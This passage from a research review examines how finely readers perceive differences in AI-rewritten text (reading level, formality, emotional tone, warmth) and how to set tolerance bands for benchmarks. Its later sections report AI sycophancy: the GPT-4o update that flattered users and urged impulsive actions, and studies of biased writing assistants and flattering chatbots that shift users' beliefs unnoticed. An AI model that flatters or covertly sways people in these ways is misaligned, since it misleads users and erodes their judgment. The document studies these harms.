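A band set as a percentage of the target made sense for length, but it doesn't for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. "The cat sat on the mat" scores −1.45, and a band of ±15% around grade 0 would have no width.

A fixed number of grades is also a problem because the starting level seems to matter. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that simplification increased reading speed most when the original text was complex. In the news articles examined in *Keep it Simple* (2021), professional editors also lowered the grade more when the original's grade was higher. The editors' choices are a reason to measure the JND at several starting levels before assuming that it stays constant, although they don't show what readers can feel.

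Any single figure would also leave out large differences between people. *Readability Research* (2021) describes these differences as a persistent finding in large readability studies and discusses staircase methods as a way to find each participant's threshold.

Until someone makes those measurements, the evidence suggests that most adult native speakers won't notice a one-grade miss, particularly if it comes from sentence length. Professionally simplifying a text by at least one and a half grades changed their reading speed by only 4%, and splitting sentences in ways that can lower the grade by five produced a difference of less than one JND. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for second-language readers and for misses caused by unfamiliar words.

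An evaluator could therefore report separately how much of a miss comes from sentence length and how much from word length. The formula gives the same error for a rewrite that scores a grade too high because of long sentences as for one that does so because of long words, but readers are more likely to notice the long words, especially if they don't know them.

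## How many levels of tone can people tell apart?

Warmth and anger have no standard formula like the one for reading difficulty, so a scale of tone has to come from people's judgments. The evidence so far suggests that readers can reliably tell apart between two and seven levels of a single emotion, fewer than some benchmarks and sliders offer. No experiment seems to have measured the just-noticeable difference (JND) for tone at 75% correct, so this range comes from calculations on data researchers collected for other purposes.

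### What raters mean by "formal"

Researchers have measured formality with a formula, the Heylighen-Dewaele score, and by asking people to rate it. For *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011), raters scored 500 sentences from blogs, news, forums and academic papers on a scale from 1 (very informal) to 5 (very formal), without being told what "formal" meant. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) covered 7,032 sentences, each rated by five people on a seven-point scale. In four comparisons, its average ratings correlated with the 2011 ones at between 0.35 and 0.68. A sentence's formality score therefore depends a good deal on who rated it and how.

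A user who asks for a more formal rewrite has an easier job than these raters, because the user can compare the rewrite with the original. Two linguistics graduates made similar comparisons for *Parallel Data Augmentation for Formality Style Transfer* (2020). They gave a rewrite 2 points if it was significantly more formal than the original, 1 if it was "just slightly more formal" and 0 otherwise. Although they had some training in linguistics and only three levels to choose from, their scores correlated at just 0.62.

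Raters also seem to agree less about style than about other qualities. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), two people judged each rewritten sentence on a continuous scale. They agreed most about whether it kept the content, less about fluency and least about style. The study also compared three automatic measures of style with these judgments. The measures' average scores for eight rewriting systems correlated with people's average scores at 0.93 to 0.97. For individual sentences, the rank correlations were only 0.33 to 0.42, which means that the measures and the people put two sentences in the same order about 67% to 71% of the time. A user receives a single text, so a tolerance band for tone needs a measure that is accurate for individual texts.

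### Choosing the most and the least

Paired comparisons avoid many of the problems of rating scales but take a lot of judgments. Best-worst scaling gets more out of each question. The judge sees four items and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. Someone who picks A as the most positive and D as the least has settled five of the six possible pairs, since A must be above B, C and D, and both B and C must be above D. Only the order of B and C remains open. Each item's score is

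score = share of times chosen as most − share of times chosen as least

and runs from −1 to 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling*, used the method to score how positive or negative thousands of words and short phrases seem. They wrote two questions for every term and collected ten answers to each. Rankings from two random halves of the answers correlated at 0.98 or more. Two or three answers per question would have given almost the same ranking.

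That reliability covers the whole range from very negative to very positive, and steering errors are usually much smaller than that range. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 of these terms. With 20 annotations per term, the scores from the two methods correlated at 0.93. But among the 83 positive phrases that contained a negating word, such as "did not harm", the correlation was −0.05. Terms in such a group probably have similar scores, which leaves little difference for either method to measure. Two versions of the same email would be similar too, so which one ranks as more positive might depend on how the experimenter asked the question.

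Kiritchenko and Mohammad also estimated what they call the least perceptible difference in sentiment. For pairs of terms at each distance on the scale, they counted how often people's answers put the higher-scoring term first. The least perceptible difference is the distance from which they could be 99.9% confident that people did better than chance. It was 0.069 for general English, 0.080 for English on Twitter and 0.087 for Arabic on Twitter.

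They compare this with the JND, but it is a much lower bar. People can beat chance with differences they aren't aware of, as Peirce and Jastrow found with weights. The figure would also shrink with more data, because the confidence interval would narrow. A better guide is their finding that agreement reaches 90% at a difference of about 0.4. If the psychometric function follows a bell curve, as signal detection theory assumes, 75% falls at

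0.4 × 0.674 ÷ 1.282 = 0.21

This is three times the published figure for general English. The whole scale would hold nine or ten JNDs of this size, or about five on each side of neutral. This count may be too high, because the same answers produced both the scores and the agreement rates. A whole text also contains many more possible distractions from its tone than a single word does.

Adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" change these scores only a little. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that adding a degree adverb changed the score of a positive word by 0.20 on average and that of a negative word by 0.17, both slightly less than the 0.21 calculated above. The paper reports that the change was less than 0.069 for about 35% of the phrases with positive words and 37% of those with negative words, although the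 counts in its table imply 27% and 33%.

The direction of the change was also hard to predict. "Certainly" made "important" more positive but "hope" less positive, and "would be very easy" scored 0.43 while plain "easy" scored 0.60. A model that adds "very" in a few places to warm up an email may make no difference that the reader notices, or may shift the tone the wrong way.

### Eight strengths of emotion

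The most direct evidence about the tone of model output comes from Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They used activation steering, as *Persona Dosing* did. They recorded the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model as it processed Reddit comments labelled with different emotions. For each emotion, they took the average activity and subtracted the average for the other emotions. They then multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to every layer of the model as it wrote.

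They tried six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. The steps were small because little was known about how fine a change people could perceive. The model responded to 19 prompts, such as one asking for a typical day in the life of a 1980s family. The 190 participants were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. Each read all 48 responses to one prompt, in random order, and rated each response from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility.

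| Target emotion | Mean rating at strength 0 | Mean rating at strength 0.35 | Effect of strength | Single-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.097 | 0.33 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.291 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.113 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.223 | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.068 | 0.24 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.043 | 0.05 |

Steering clearly worked for five of the six emotions. Surprise did not rise, and raters hardly agreed on how much of it a text contained.

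The effect of strength is given as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that strength explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. The much larger effects in the abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, compare texts steered towards different emotions. They show that people can tell a disgusted text from a joyful one, but not whether people can tell two strengths of disgust apart. The figures in the table are also not quite what a slider designer needs, because they average over texts steered towards all six emotions. Joy's 0.223, for example, partly reflects a fall in joy ratings from 2.49 to 0.06 in texts steered towards disgust.

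Diallo and colleagues list the average ratings at every strength but don't test whether neighbouring ones differ, so their paper doesn't show whether people could tell one strength from the next. Some averages fell as the strength increased. Between strengths of 0.10 and 0.15, fear fell from 2.29 to 2.17 and anger from 1.97 to 1.63. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then dropped to 3.83.

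One of the largest increases between neighbours was for disgust, from 3.21 at 0.20 to 4.54 at 0.25. The standard deviations were 2.76 and 2.52, so the calculation applied earlier to Trott and Rivière's difficulty ratings gives

Φ((4.54 − 3.21) ÷ √(2.76² + 2.52²)) = Φ(0.36) = 64%

The same method gives an estimate that people would correctly rank an unsteered text and one at the peak of the range (0.30) 77% of the time for anger and 72% for joy. The whole usable range would then span about one just-noticeable difference (JND), enough for two levels of tone.

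As with the difficulty ratings, this estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the standard deviations include differences between prompts and between people. The ratings also bunch up near zero, so they don't really follow a bell curve.

Single-rater agreement offers a second estimate that leaves out the differences between prompts. A value of 0.43 means that about 43% of the variation in individual ratings of a prompt's texts came from the texts themselves, and the rest from the raters. Suppose that steering strength caused all the differences between the eight texts and spaced them evenly. Then the full range in JNDs is roughly

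range = 3 × √(agreement ÷ (1 − agreement))

where the 3 combines the spread of eight evenly spaced points with the 0.95 units of noise in one JND. The range comes to 2.6 JNDs for disgust, 2.1 for anger and 1.7 for sadness. One step of 0.05 in disgust would be about 0.4 JNDs, and readers would get the order right only 60% of the time.

This estimate has errors in both directions. Some differences between the texts had nothing to do with strength, which makes the range look too large, but some raters gave high or low numbers to everything, and the disagreement this added makes the range look too small. Still, two or three distinct levels seem far more plausible than eight.

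### What steering changed besides the emotion

Not all of that range is usable, because strong steering made the texts harder to understand. For disgust, comprehensibility started at 5.83 and was still 5.70 at a strength of 0.15, but it fell to 4.97 at 0.20 and 2.77 at 0.35. Strength had a bigger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on any emotion.

Diallo and colleagues therefore suggest strengths of around 0.15. At that strength, however, the disgust rating was only 1.98, having completed 30% of its total rise. If the total rise is 2.6 JNDs, the clear part of the range covers about 0.8 JNDs, so a typical reader might not reliably notice even the strongest setting in that part. The joy rating, by contrast, had completed 60% of its rise to the peak by 0.15.

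Steering towards one negative emotion also raised others. In the texts steered towards anger, perceived disgust rose from 0.70 to 2.68, almost as high as anger itself. This is a side effect for someone who wants an angrier complaint. Steering towards disgust raised anger from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30, and steering towards fear raised sadness from 1.18 to 2.28.

An automatic emotion classifier mostly missed this. Its scores for unrequested emotions tended to stay flat or fall as the steering got stronger. The main exception was steering toward anger, where its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5 while its anger score reached only about 0.2. Yet its average scores for the requested emotion closely tracked people's, with correlations of 0.97 or more for disgust, fear and sadness. An evaluator who checked only the requested emotion would therefore have good reason to trust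 the classifier, and might then use it to measure side effects that it mostly misses.

The steering changed the content as well. In the unsteered response about the 1980s, the children wake to the smell of bacon and the family watches *The Cosby Show*. Under strong steering towards sadness, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay and the children feel unloved. Readers could tell these two texts apart by the plot alone. A user who asks for a slightly sadder version of a letter wants the same facts in a different tone, and that difference could be harder to notice.

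Other work on emotional steering has used only automatic measures. In *Conversations*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) steered a Llama model towards emotional support and found that its average score for joyful words rose from 0.125 to 0.135. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but they did not ask readers whether the responses felt more joyful.

### Ten levels of anger

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, made an early attempt at a finer scale. They asked models to answer questions at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. To place the answers on a scale, GPT-4 compared them in pairs and picked, for example, the angrier one. (For conciseness they simply counted words.)

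They turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system chess players use, which is the Bradley-Terry model on a logarithmic scale:

chance that A seems angrier than B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A sentence rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of being judged the angrier of the two. Average anger ratings ranged from 860 at the lowest level, with sentences like "Let's work on this issue together", to 2,134 at the highest, with sentences like "I won't tolerate this madness!"

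Neighbouring levels are about 140 points apart, so

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−140 ÷ 400)) = 69%

This falls short of a JND. To reach 75%, the odds must be 3 to 1, which takes a lead of

400 × log(3) = 191 points

The whole range covers 1,274 points, or 6.7 JNDs. That is enough for seven levels, including the two at the ends, that people could tell apart at the usual standard. With ten levels, two texts would have to be two levels apart for a reader to be reasonably sure of a difference. The reader would then have an 83% chance of putting them in the right order.

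Two of the example sentences show how uncertain the order of neighbouring levels is. "We're not on the same page" comes from a higher level than "I'm quite upset about this", but many readers would surely rank them the other way round.

These percentages come from GPT-4's choices, but Zhou and colleagues also showed people pairs of sentences with a wide range of rating gaps. The share who chose the higher-rated sentence followed the Elo curve closely. Ratings based on the weaker GPT-3.5 matched people's choices less well.

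The human check pooled different people's answers, which could hide differences between them. Someone sensitive to anger may distinguish all ten levels, and someone else only four or five. The texts also differ in content, which adds noise. Among the longer examples, a level-3 answer is an apology for a messy kitchen, a level-6 answer is a message chasing a late refund, and a level-7 answer is a complaint about people who jump queues. Without that noise, a user revising a single text might distinguish more than seven levels in the same range.

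However, that user will rarely need the full range. The calmest of the longer examples compares the truth to a gentle stream carving its path through a landscape, which would be out of place in a work email. If ordinary emails cover only the middle half of the scale, they span about three JNDs.

A model's output can also miss the requested level. GPT-4's average anger at each requested level was off by about 0.5, and its answers to different questions at the same level varied with a standard deviation of about 1. Zhou and colleagues give no unit, but these figures make most sense as levels. If so, two texts requested one level apart will seem to be in the right order about 66% of the time, compared with 69% if answers at the same level didn't vary.

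The wording used to request each level affected how accurately models produced it. With a standard list running from "extremely not" angry to "extremely" angry, GPT-4's average error was 1.00, twice as large as with phrases chosen for that model and emotion. The best phrases also varied between models. To get level 3 of formality, Zhou and colleagues had to ask GPT-4 for something "highly inappropriate", while Llama 2 produced the same level when asked for a neutral style. A slider that sends its labels to the model as instructions may therefore produce the wrong level even when users understand the labels.

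### Five positions or seven?

Some models can produce five levels of tone that a careful judge can put in order. When Labroo and colleagues asked Gemma-12B for stories at five levels of politeness, GPT-4.1's ranking matched the requested order with an average correlation of 0.98. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the average would be 0.98 if one set of stories in five had a single swap and the rest were in perfect order. The average fell to 0.72 when the prompt also specified a level of clarity that varied at random from story to story.

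The first result suggests that five levels of politeness can be at least one JND apart for GPT-4.1, though not necessarily for people. Labroo and colleagues found that the model's choices aligned fairly well with those of human participants. But the model compared every pair of stories twice, once in each order, and the ranking combined all the comparisons. A person who reads each story once is likely to make more mistakes.

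Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven levels of various qualities in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. Their interface turns words in a prompt, such as "funny" or "formal", into sliders with seven positions. Moving a slider strengthens or weakens that word's effect on the model's choice of each next word. A model judge rated the intensity of the results from 1 to 7. On average, each requested step raised the rating by 0.61 points, compared with 0.32 when the prompt simply gave a number such as "formality: 2/7". Perfect control would raise it by 1 point per step.

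It worked less well for some of the qualities people are most likely to ask for. Each step added only 0.25 points of warmth, compared with 0.40 for numbers in the prompt. For friendliness, the figures were 0.10 and 0.34. The judge is also imprecise. Three of the researchers rated 126 of the outputs, and their agreement with the judge was moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

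More importantly, the test covered a far wider range than the slider does. Its seven levels ran from −10 to 10 on the method's internal control, in steps of 3.3. The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, so all seven of its positions fall within a single step of the test. Zhang and colleagues sensibly chose this range because the effect levelled off beyond it, but the test can't show whether anyone would notice a move from one slider position to the next.

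Their examples suggest that the ends of the slider are easy to tell apart. At 0, an announcement of a campus event begins "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day on April 22nd." At 1, an exclamation mark replaces the full stop and the announcement invites readers to "come be part of" a greener campus. At 3, it tells them to get ready to celebrate, connect and make a difference. The slider has two steps between 0 and 1, and readers could easily miss a change of one step, or half that difference.

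Users still found the sliders helpful. Twelve people used the interface to reproduce target texts and then for their own writing. About half of the sliders they created were for tone, and sliders accounted for more than four fifths of their adjustments. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of the four target preferences, compared with 3.31 when they used ordinary prompts with the same model.

A slider can help even if neighbouring positions feel the same, because the user can keep moving it until the text changes enough. But a benchmark that sets a separate target for each of the seven positions would penalise a model for confusing levels that readers can't tell apart.

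## Which misses matter to users, and is noticing the right test?

A user may notice that an email came out slightly warmer than they asked for, and send it anyway. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest miss people can detect. The acceptability threshold is the size of miss at which a stated share of users, often half, object or would ask for a change. This threshold can be much larger than the JND, or smaller, as when a text must fit a strict character limit.

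### Noticing a difference and acting on it

Hearing research offers one of the clearest comparisons of the two thresholds. Some hearing aids raise the speech-to-noise ratio, which is the level of speech relative to background noise, measured in decibels (dB). In *The Just-Noticeable Difference in Speech-to-Noise Ratio*, McShefferty, Whitmer and Akeroyd played people the same sentence twice in noise, at two different ratios, and asked which was clearer. They varied the overall volume at random so that loudness alone was little help. Across 69 people with normal or impaired hearing, the JND averaged 3 dB for 79% correct answers. It would be about 2.5 dB by the 75% convention.

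*The just meaningful difference in speech-to-noise ratio*, a follow-up study, tested whether people would act on such a difference. In one experiment, participants heard "your device" and then "a different device", and said whether they would swap. In two others, they said whether they would go to a clinic to get the improvement. The just-meaningful difference was the smallest improvement for which significantly more than half of the answers were yes, and it was mostly 6 to 8 dB. A listener with a JND of 3 dB would pick the clearer of two sentences 6 dB apart about 95% of the time. So most people would act only on an improvement large enough for them to hear almost every time.

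The starting level affected willingness to act more than it affected noticing. When the speech was already 6 dB louder than the noise, the JND rose from 2.8 to 3.7 dB. But in two of the three experiments, even the largest improvement tested at that starting level, 8 dB, did not produce a clear majority willing to act. A person's JND also did not predict their just-meaningful difference, so multiplying the JND by a constant won't give that person's acceptability threshold.

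Dentists face the same problem when they match a crown to the neighbouring teeth. Paravina, Ghinea and colleagues (2015) showed pairs of ceramic samples in a viewing booth to 175 dental professionals, students and laypeople. Half of them could see a colour difference of 1.2 units, but the difference had to reach 2.7 units before half called the match unacceptable. In *Intraoral determination of the tolerance of dentists*, a person wore a denture with interchangeable teeth, and 28 dentists said whether they saw a mismatch and whether they would remake the tooth. Tejada Casado, Herrera Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the CIEDE2000 thresholds for lightness, chroma, and hue differences in dentistry*, used simulated images of teeth to test lightness and chroma (the intensity of the colour) separately. The last column below is the ratio between the threshold for seeing a difference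 and the threshold for finding it unacceptable.

| What people judged | Noticeable difference | Unacceptable, or worth acting on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in noise | 3 dB | 6–8 dB | 2.0–2.7 |
| Ceramic samples in a booth | 1.2 units | 2.7 units | 2.3 |
| A denture tooth in the mouth | 2.6 units | 5.5 units | 2.1 |
| Lightness of a tooth image | 1.04 units | 2.82 units | 2.7 |
| Chroma of a tooth image | 1.58 units | 3.04 units | 1.9 |

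All the ratios are between about two and three. If text length behaved the same way, a 15% JND would correspond to an acceptability threshold of roughly 30% to 50%.

There are good reasons not to rely on that figure. The two fields measure noticing differently: the hearing JND uses 79% correct in a forced choice, while the dental one uses the point at which half of the observers say they see a difference. The time needed to fix the problem also differs. Going to a clinic takes an afternoon and remaking a crown takes longer, but asking a chatbot for another version takes a few seconds. Users may therefore reject rewrites for faults that are much smaller, relative to the JND, than those that would send them to a clinic.

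The dental thresholds show that a profession can base tolerances on perception. In its Standard No. 161, the American Dental Association tells dentists to use Paravina and colleagues' figures of 1.2 and 2.7 when they assess colour matches. But both thresholds were about twice as large in the mouth as in the booth, so a tolerance measured under ideal conditions may be stricter than everyday use requires. The choice of judges also matters, since Tejada Casado and colleagues found laypeople more tolerant than dentists of differences in lightness and chroma. Professional editors might likewise object to rewrites that ordinary users would accept.

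### Asking people whether anything changed

A forced choice needs two versions side by side. Medical researchers often can't arrange that, because a patient's health before treatment is no longer there to compare. They use an anchor instead, which is a plain question about whether the patient feels better, worse or the same. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (2021), brought the method into psychology with a study of 775 people's moods:

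1. Participants rated how strongly they felt 20 emotions, such as "proud" or "irritable", from 1 to 5.
2. Two or five days later they rated the same emotions again.
3. They then said whether their positive emotions were much weaker, a little weaker, the same, a little stronger or much stronger than the first time, and did the same for their negative emotions.
4. Anvari and Lakens averaged the change in scores among people who had chosen "a little", and subtracted the average change among those who had chosen "the same".

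The subtraction made a large difference. People who said they felt the same scored lower the second time, by 0.18 points for positive emotions and 0.11 for negative ones, perhaps because people tend to give higher answers the first time they fill in a questionnaire. Among those who felt "a little more positive", scores for positive emotions rose by only 0.08, but by 0.26 relative to the people who felt the same.

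A steering study could ask readers to rate the warmth of an email and then of a rewrite, and to say whether the rewrite was a little warmer. Suppose an automatic classifier's warmth score rises by 3 points when readers say the warmth is the same and by 11 points when they say the rewrite is a little warmer. The smallest change readers report would then be about 8 points, the difference between the two.

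This figure is the average change among people who reported a small difference. Some of them would have reported a smaller one, so the figure is not a JND. It is not an acceptability threshold either, because someone who finds the rewrite a little warmer may be pleased, indifferent or annoyed. The experimenter also has to ask whether they would send it. The anchor is also imprecise. In the mood study, people's answers correlated with their actual change in score at 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.42 for negative ones, a little below the 0.5 that some researchers recommend.

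### Which misses cost most?

A tolerance band may need to be wider on one side of the target than on the other. Anvari and Lakens found that people who felt slightly worse had changed more than people who felt slightly better. Positive emotions fell by 0.39 points in people who felt a little less positive and rose by 0.26 in those who felt a little more positive. Negative emotions rose by 0.33 in people who felt a little more negative and fell by 0.21 in those who felt a little less negative. The hearing study found a similar asymmetry in its first clinic experiment. At the two noisier starting levels, people wanted an improvement of 6 dB before they would make the trip, but would put up with any deterioration smaller than 8 dB.

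The effort of repairing a miss is probably a better guide to whether overshooting or undershooting matters more for text, since we can't infer this from moods or hearing aids. For length, this supports LIFEBench's heavier penalty for outputs that are too short. A user who wanted an article cut to 450 words and got 300 has to go back to the original to find what is missing. For tone, overshooting may be worse because the user might have to apologise for it. The user can follow an email that is too cold with a warmer one, but an over-familiar message to a new client is hard to take back.

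A reply that moves in the wrong direction is a worse miss than its distance from the target suggests. Suppose a user asks for an email one JND warmer. One reply lands 2.5 JNDs above the original, and another lands half a JND below it. Both miss the target by 1.5 JNDs, so they have the same steering error. But readers comparing each reply with the original would judge the first one warmer 95% of the time and the second one warmer only 37% of the time, so most would say the second reply did the opposite of what the user asked.

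Users can easily overlook side effects because they are checking the attribute they asked for. The most serious side effects may not be matters of style. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. A user who asks for warmth and gets it will think the model has hit the target, and a benchmark whose goal-space has no axis for accuracy will also count the result as a success.

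Drift can pass every check that looks at one reply at a time. If each reply in a long conversation is 0.2 JNDs warmer than the one before, a reader comparing neighbouring replies would pick the warmer one only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After ten steps the total change is 2 JNDs, and a reader comparing the first reply with the latest would be right 91% of the time. An evaluator can catch this by comparing every reply with the original target instead of with the previous reply.

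The user's own standard may also shift. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. On their own, they ended up with almost no bias. They then did 300 more trials, in which they gave an answer and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the system disagreed, they changed their minds about a third of the time. Working with it made their judgments more biased. If something similar happens with tone, a user who gets used to gushing replies will stop finding them gushing.

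Small changes don't always add up, though, because other processes can cancel them out. *Not all effects are indispensable* argues that psychologists shouldn't assume small effects accumulate and should make the argument separately for each case. In a conversation, for example, a user can counteract small changes by telling the model to tone it down.

### Text that feels like the writer's own

A user can also edit the output until it seems right, which is a more demanding test of acceptability than a rating. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this with 81 people, using writing where a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. For some tasks, participants listed a few details, an OpenAI model wrote a draft from them, and the participants spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. For other tasks,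 they wrote the whole text alone.

Baumler and colleagues measured style with a model that places texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards the participant's own unassisted writing and 0.41 away from model-written text, but the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the participant's, by 1.43 standard deviations.

Despite this gap, the participants rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. The ratings differed by 0.01 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.19 rules out all but a small difference. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose editing a draft and 20 chose writing alone.

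Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may not have noticed the remaining traces of the model's style, perhaps because they were looking for well-known signs such as em dashes. Or they may have noticed the traces but not considered them relevant to their own style. In the first case the miss was below their JND, and in the second it was above the JND but below their acceptability threshold. To tell these apart, an experimenter could remove the remaining traces from a passage, ask the writer which version sounds more like them, and then ask whether they would be happy to use the other one.

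The measured gap may also be too large, because participants wrote alone on different tasks from the ones they edited, and a person's style may differ between wedding vows and a letter of apology. The letters were never sent, and a friend who knows the writer well might notice what the writer missed.

Edited texts by different people were 1.42 standard deviations more similar to one another than their unassisted texts were. No participant could see this drawback, because someone who reads only their own vows can't tell that they sound like other people's.

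### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, even though people had noticed a change in the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

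Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of behaviour and its A/B tests had generally looked good. The A/B tests tracked ratings and usage among a small number of users trying the new version. But some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". They weren't looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

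OpenAI thinks the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

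If OpenAI had used the JND as its criterion, the testers' unease might have counted for more, since it showed that people could detect a difference. An acceptability threshold based on users' ratings would have allowed the update, because users liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions even when A/B tests look good. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, which omits how many testers had doubts and how strongly users preferred the update.

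### When people don't notice the effect

The most serious objection to perceptual bands is that a change can escape notice and still alter what someone understands, trusts or believes. If that happens often, a band based on the JND will allow the misses that users can't guard against.

The best support for it comes from experiments on autocomplete. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people across two experiments wrote about contentious issues, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those who used the assistant had attitudes closer to its position afterwards, yet most were unaware of the bias or its influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Neither warning people beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards made a difference.

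Sycophancy has a similar effect on personal judgments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. An acceptability threshold based on such ratings would favour the harmful model, as OpenAI's user tests did.

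Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether being aware of a chatbot's sycophancy protects people from its effects. They had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added warning about the social harm this can do. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people felt they were in the conflict or how willing they were to make amends.

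That is weaker evidence than it may seem. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so they created little extra awareness that could have protected anyone. The study's threshold for the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four comparisons between these banners and no banner ruled out a benefit of that size. The banners also gave a general warning, which isn't the same as noticing that a particular reply is flattering you.

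Some evidence points the other way. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), people who didn't know where a set of statements about gender came from agreed more with the unbiased ones than with the biased ones, which suggests some awareness of the bias or resistance to it. But they were judging finished statements, and someone who accepts a suggestion mid-sentence may be less likely to notice bias because they are thinking about their essay.

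None of these experiments shows that a change smaller than one JND can shift beliefs. Each participant saw only one version of the assistant or chatbot. Many could probably have picked out the biased suggestion if they had seen it next to a neutral one. A JND measures whether people can detect a difference in a direct comparison, not whether they notice it in ordinary use. A band of one JND is therefore stricter than the objection implies. The chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, which was instructed to treat everything the user had done as justified, would probably have fallen outside it.

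Even so, changes that users don't notice may still affect their beliefs. Simplifying the *Guardian* articles raised comprehension by 2.3 percentage points, although readers probably didn't notice the gain in speed. A shift in political attitudes of that size would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

### Setting the band by the outcome

A tolerance band can be based on an attribute's effect on comprehension or belief rather than on whether people perceive a difference. An experimenter can vary the attribute in steps, measure that effect instead of asking which version seems stronger, and set the band at the largest change whose effect is still acceptable.

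Suppose a benchmark scores sycophancy from 0 to 100 and people can just notice a difference of 12 points. An experiment finds that every 10 points make users more convinced that they are right, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the designers will accept a shift of at most 0.1, the band is

10 × (0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 5 points

which is less than half the JND. A cautious designer would also allow for uncertainty in the estimate. If the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.1 to 0.3, using the upper end would shrink the band to 3.3 points. The band should also be one-sided here, because a model that flatters less than requested does no comparable harm.

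Designers still have to decide how large a shift in belief is acceptable, and measuring perception can't settle that. The experiments also need many participants. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many, or 2,800 per group. Testing a single conversation also can't show the effects of months of use.

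For most requests about length, formality or sentence complexity, this would be a waste of money, and it is sensible to base the band on what readers notice or object to. Warmth needs more care, so a benchmark could use a perceptual band to decide whether the email is warm enough, and check separately that the warmer model still gets its facts right and tells users when they are wrong.

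## Can a language model stand in for human judges?

Measuring a single JND takes hundreds of human judgments, and a benchmark may need separate JNDs for warmth, formality and difficulty, at several starting levels and for several kinds of text. Many evaluations avoid collecting these judgments by using a language model as the judge. To set a perceptual tolerance band, a model judge would have to put texts in the same order as people do and rate the differences between them as similar in size. It would also have to get close pairs wrong about as often as people do, because the JND depends on how often people make these errors.

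### Getting the order right

Language models often rank things much as people do. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated for emotion. GPT-4o's average ratings of words correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, and at 0.79 for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is).

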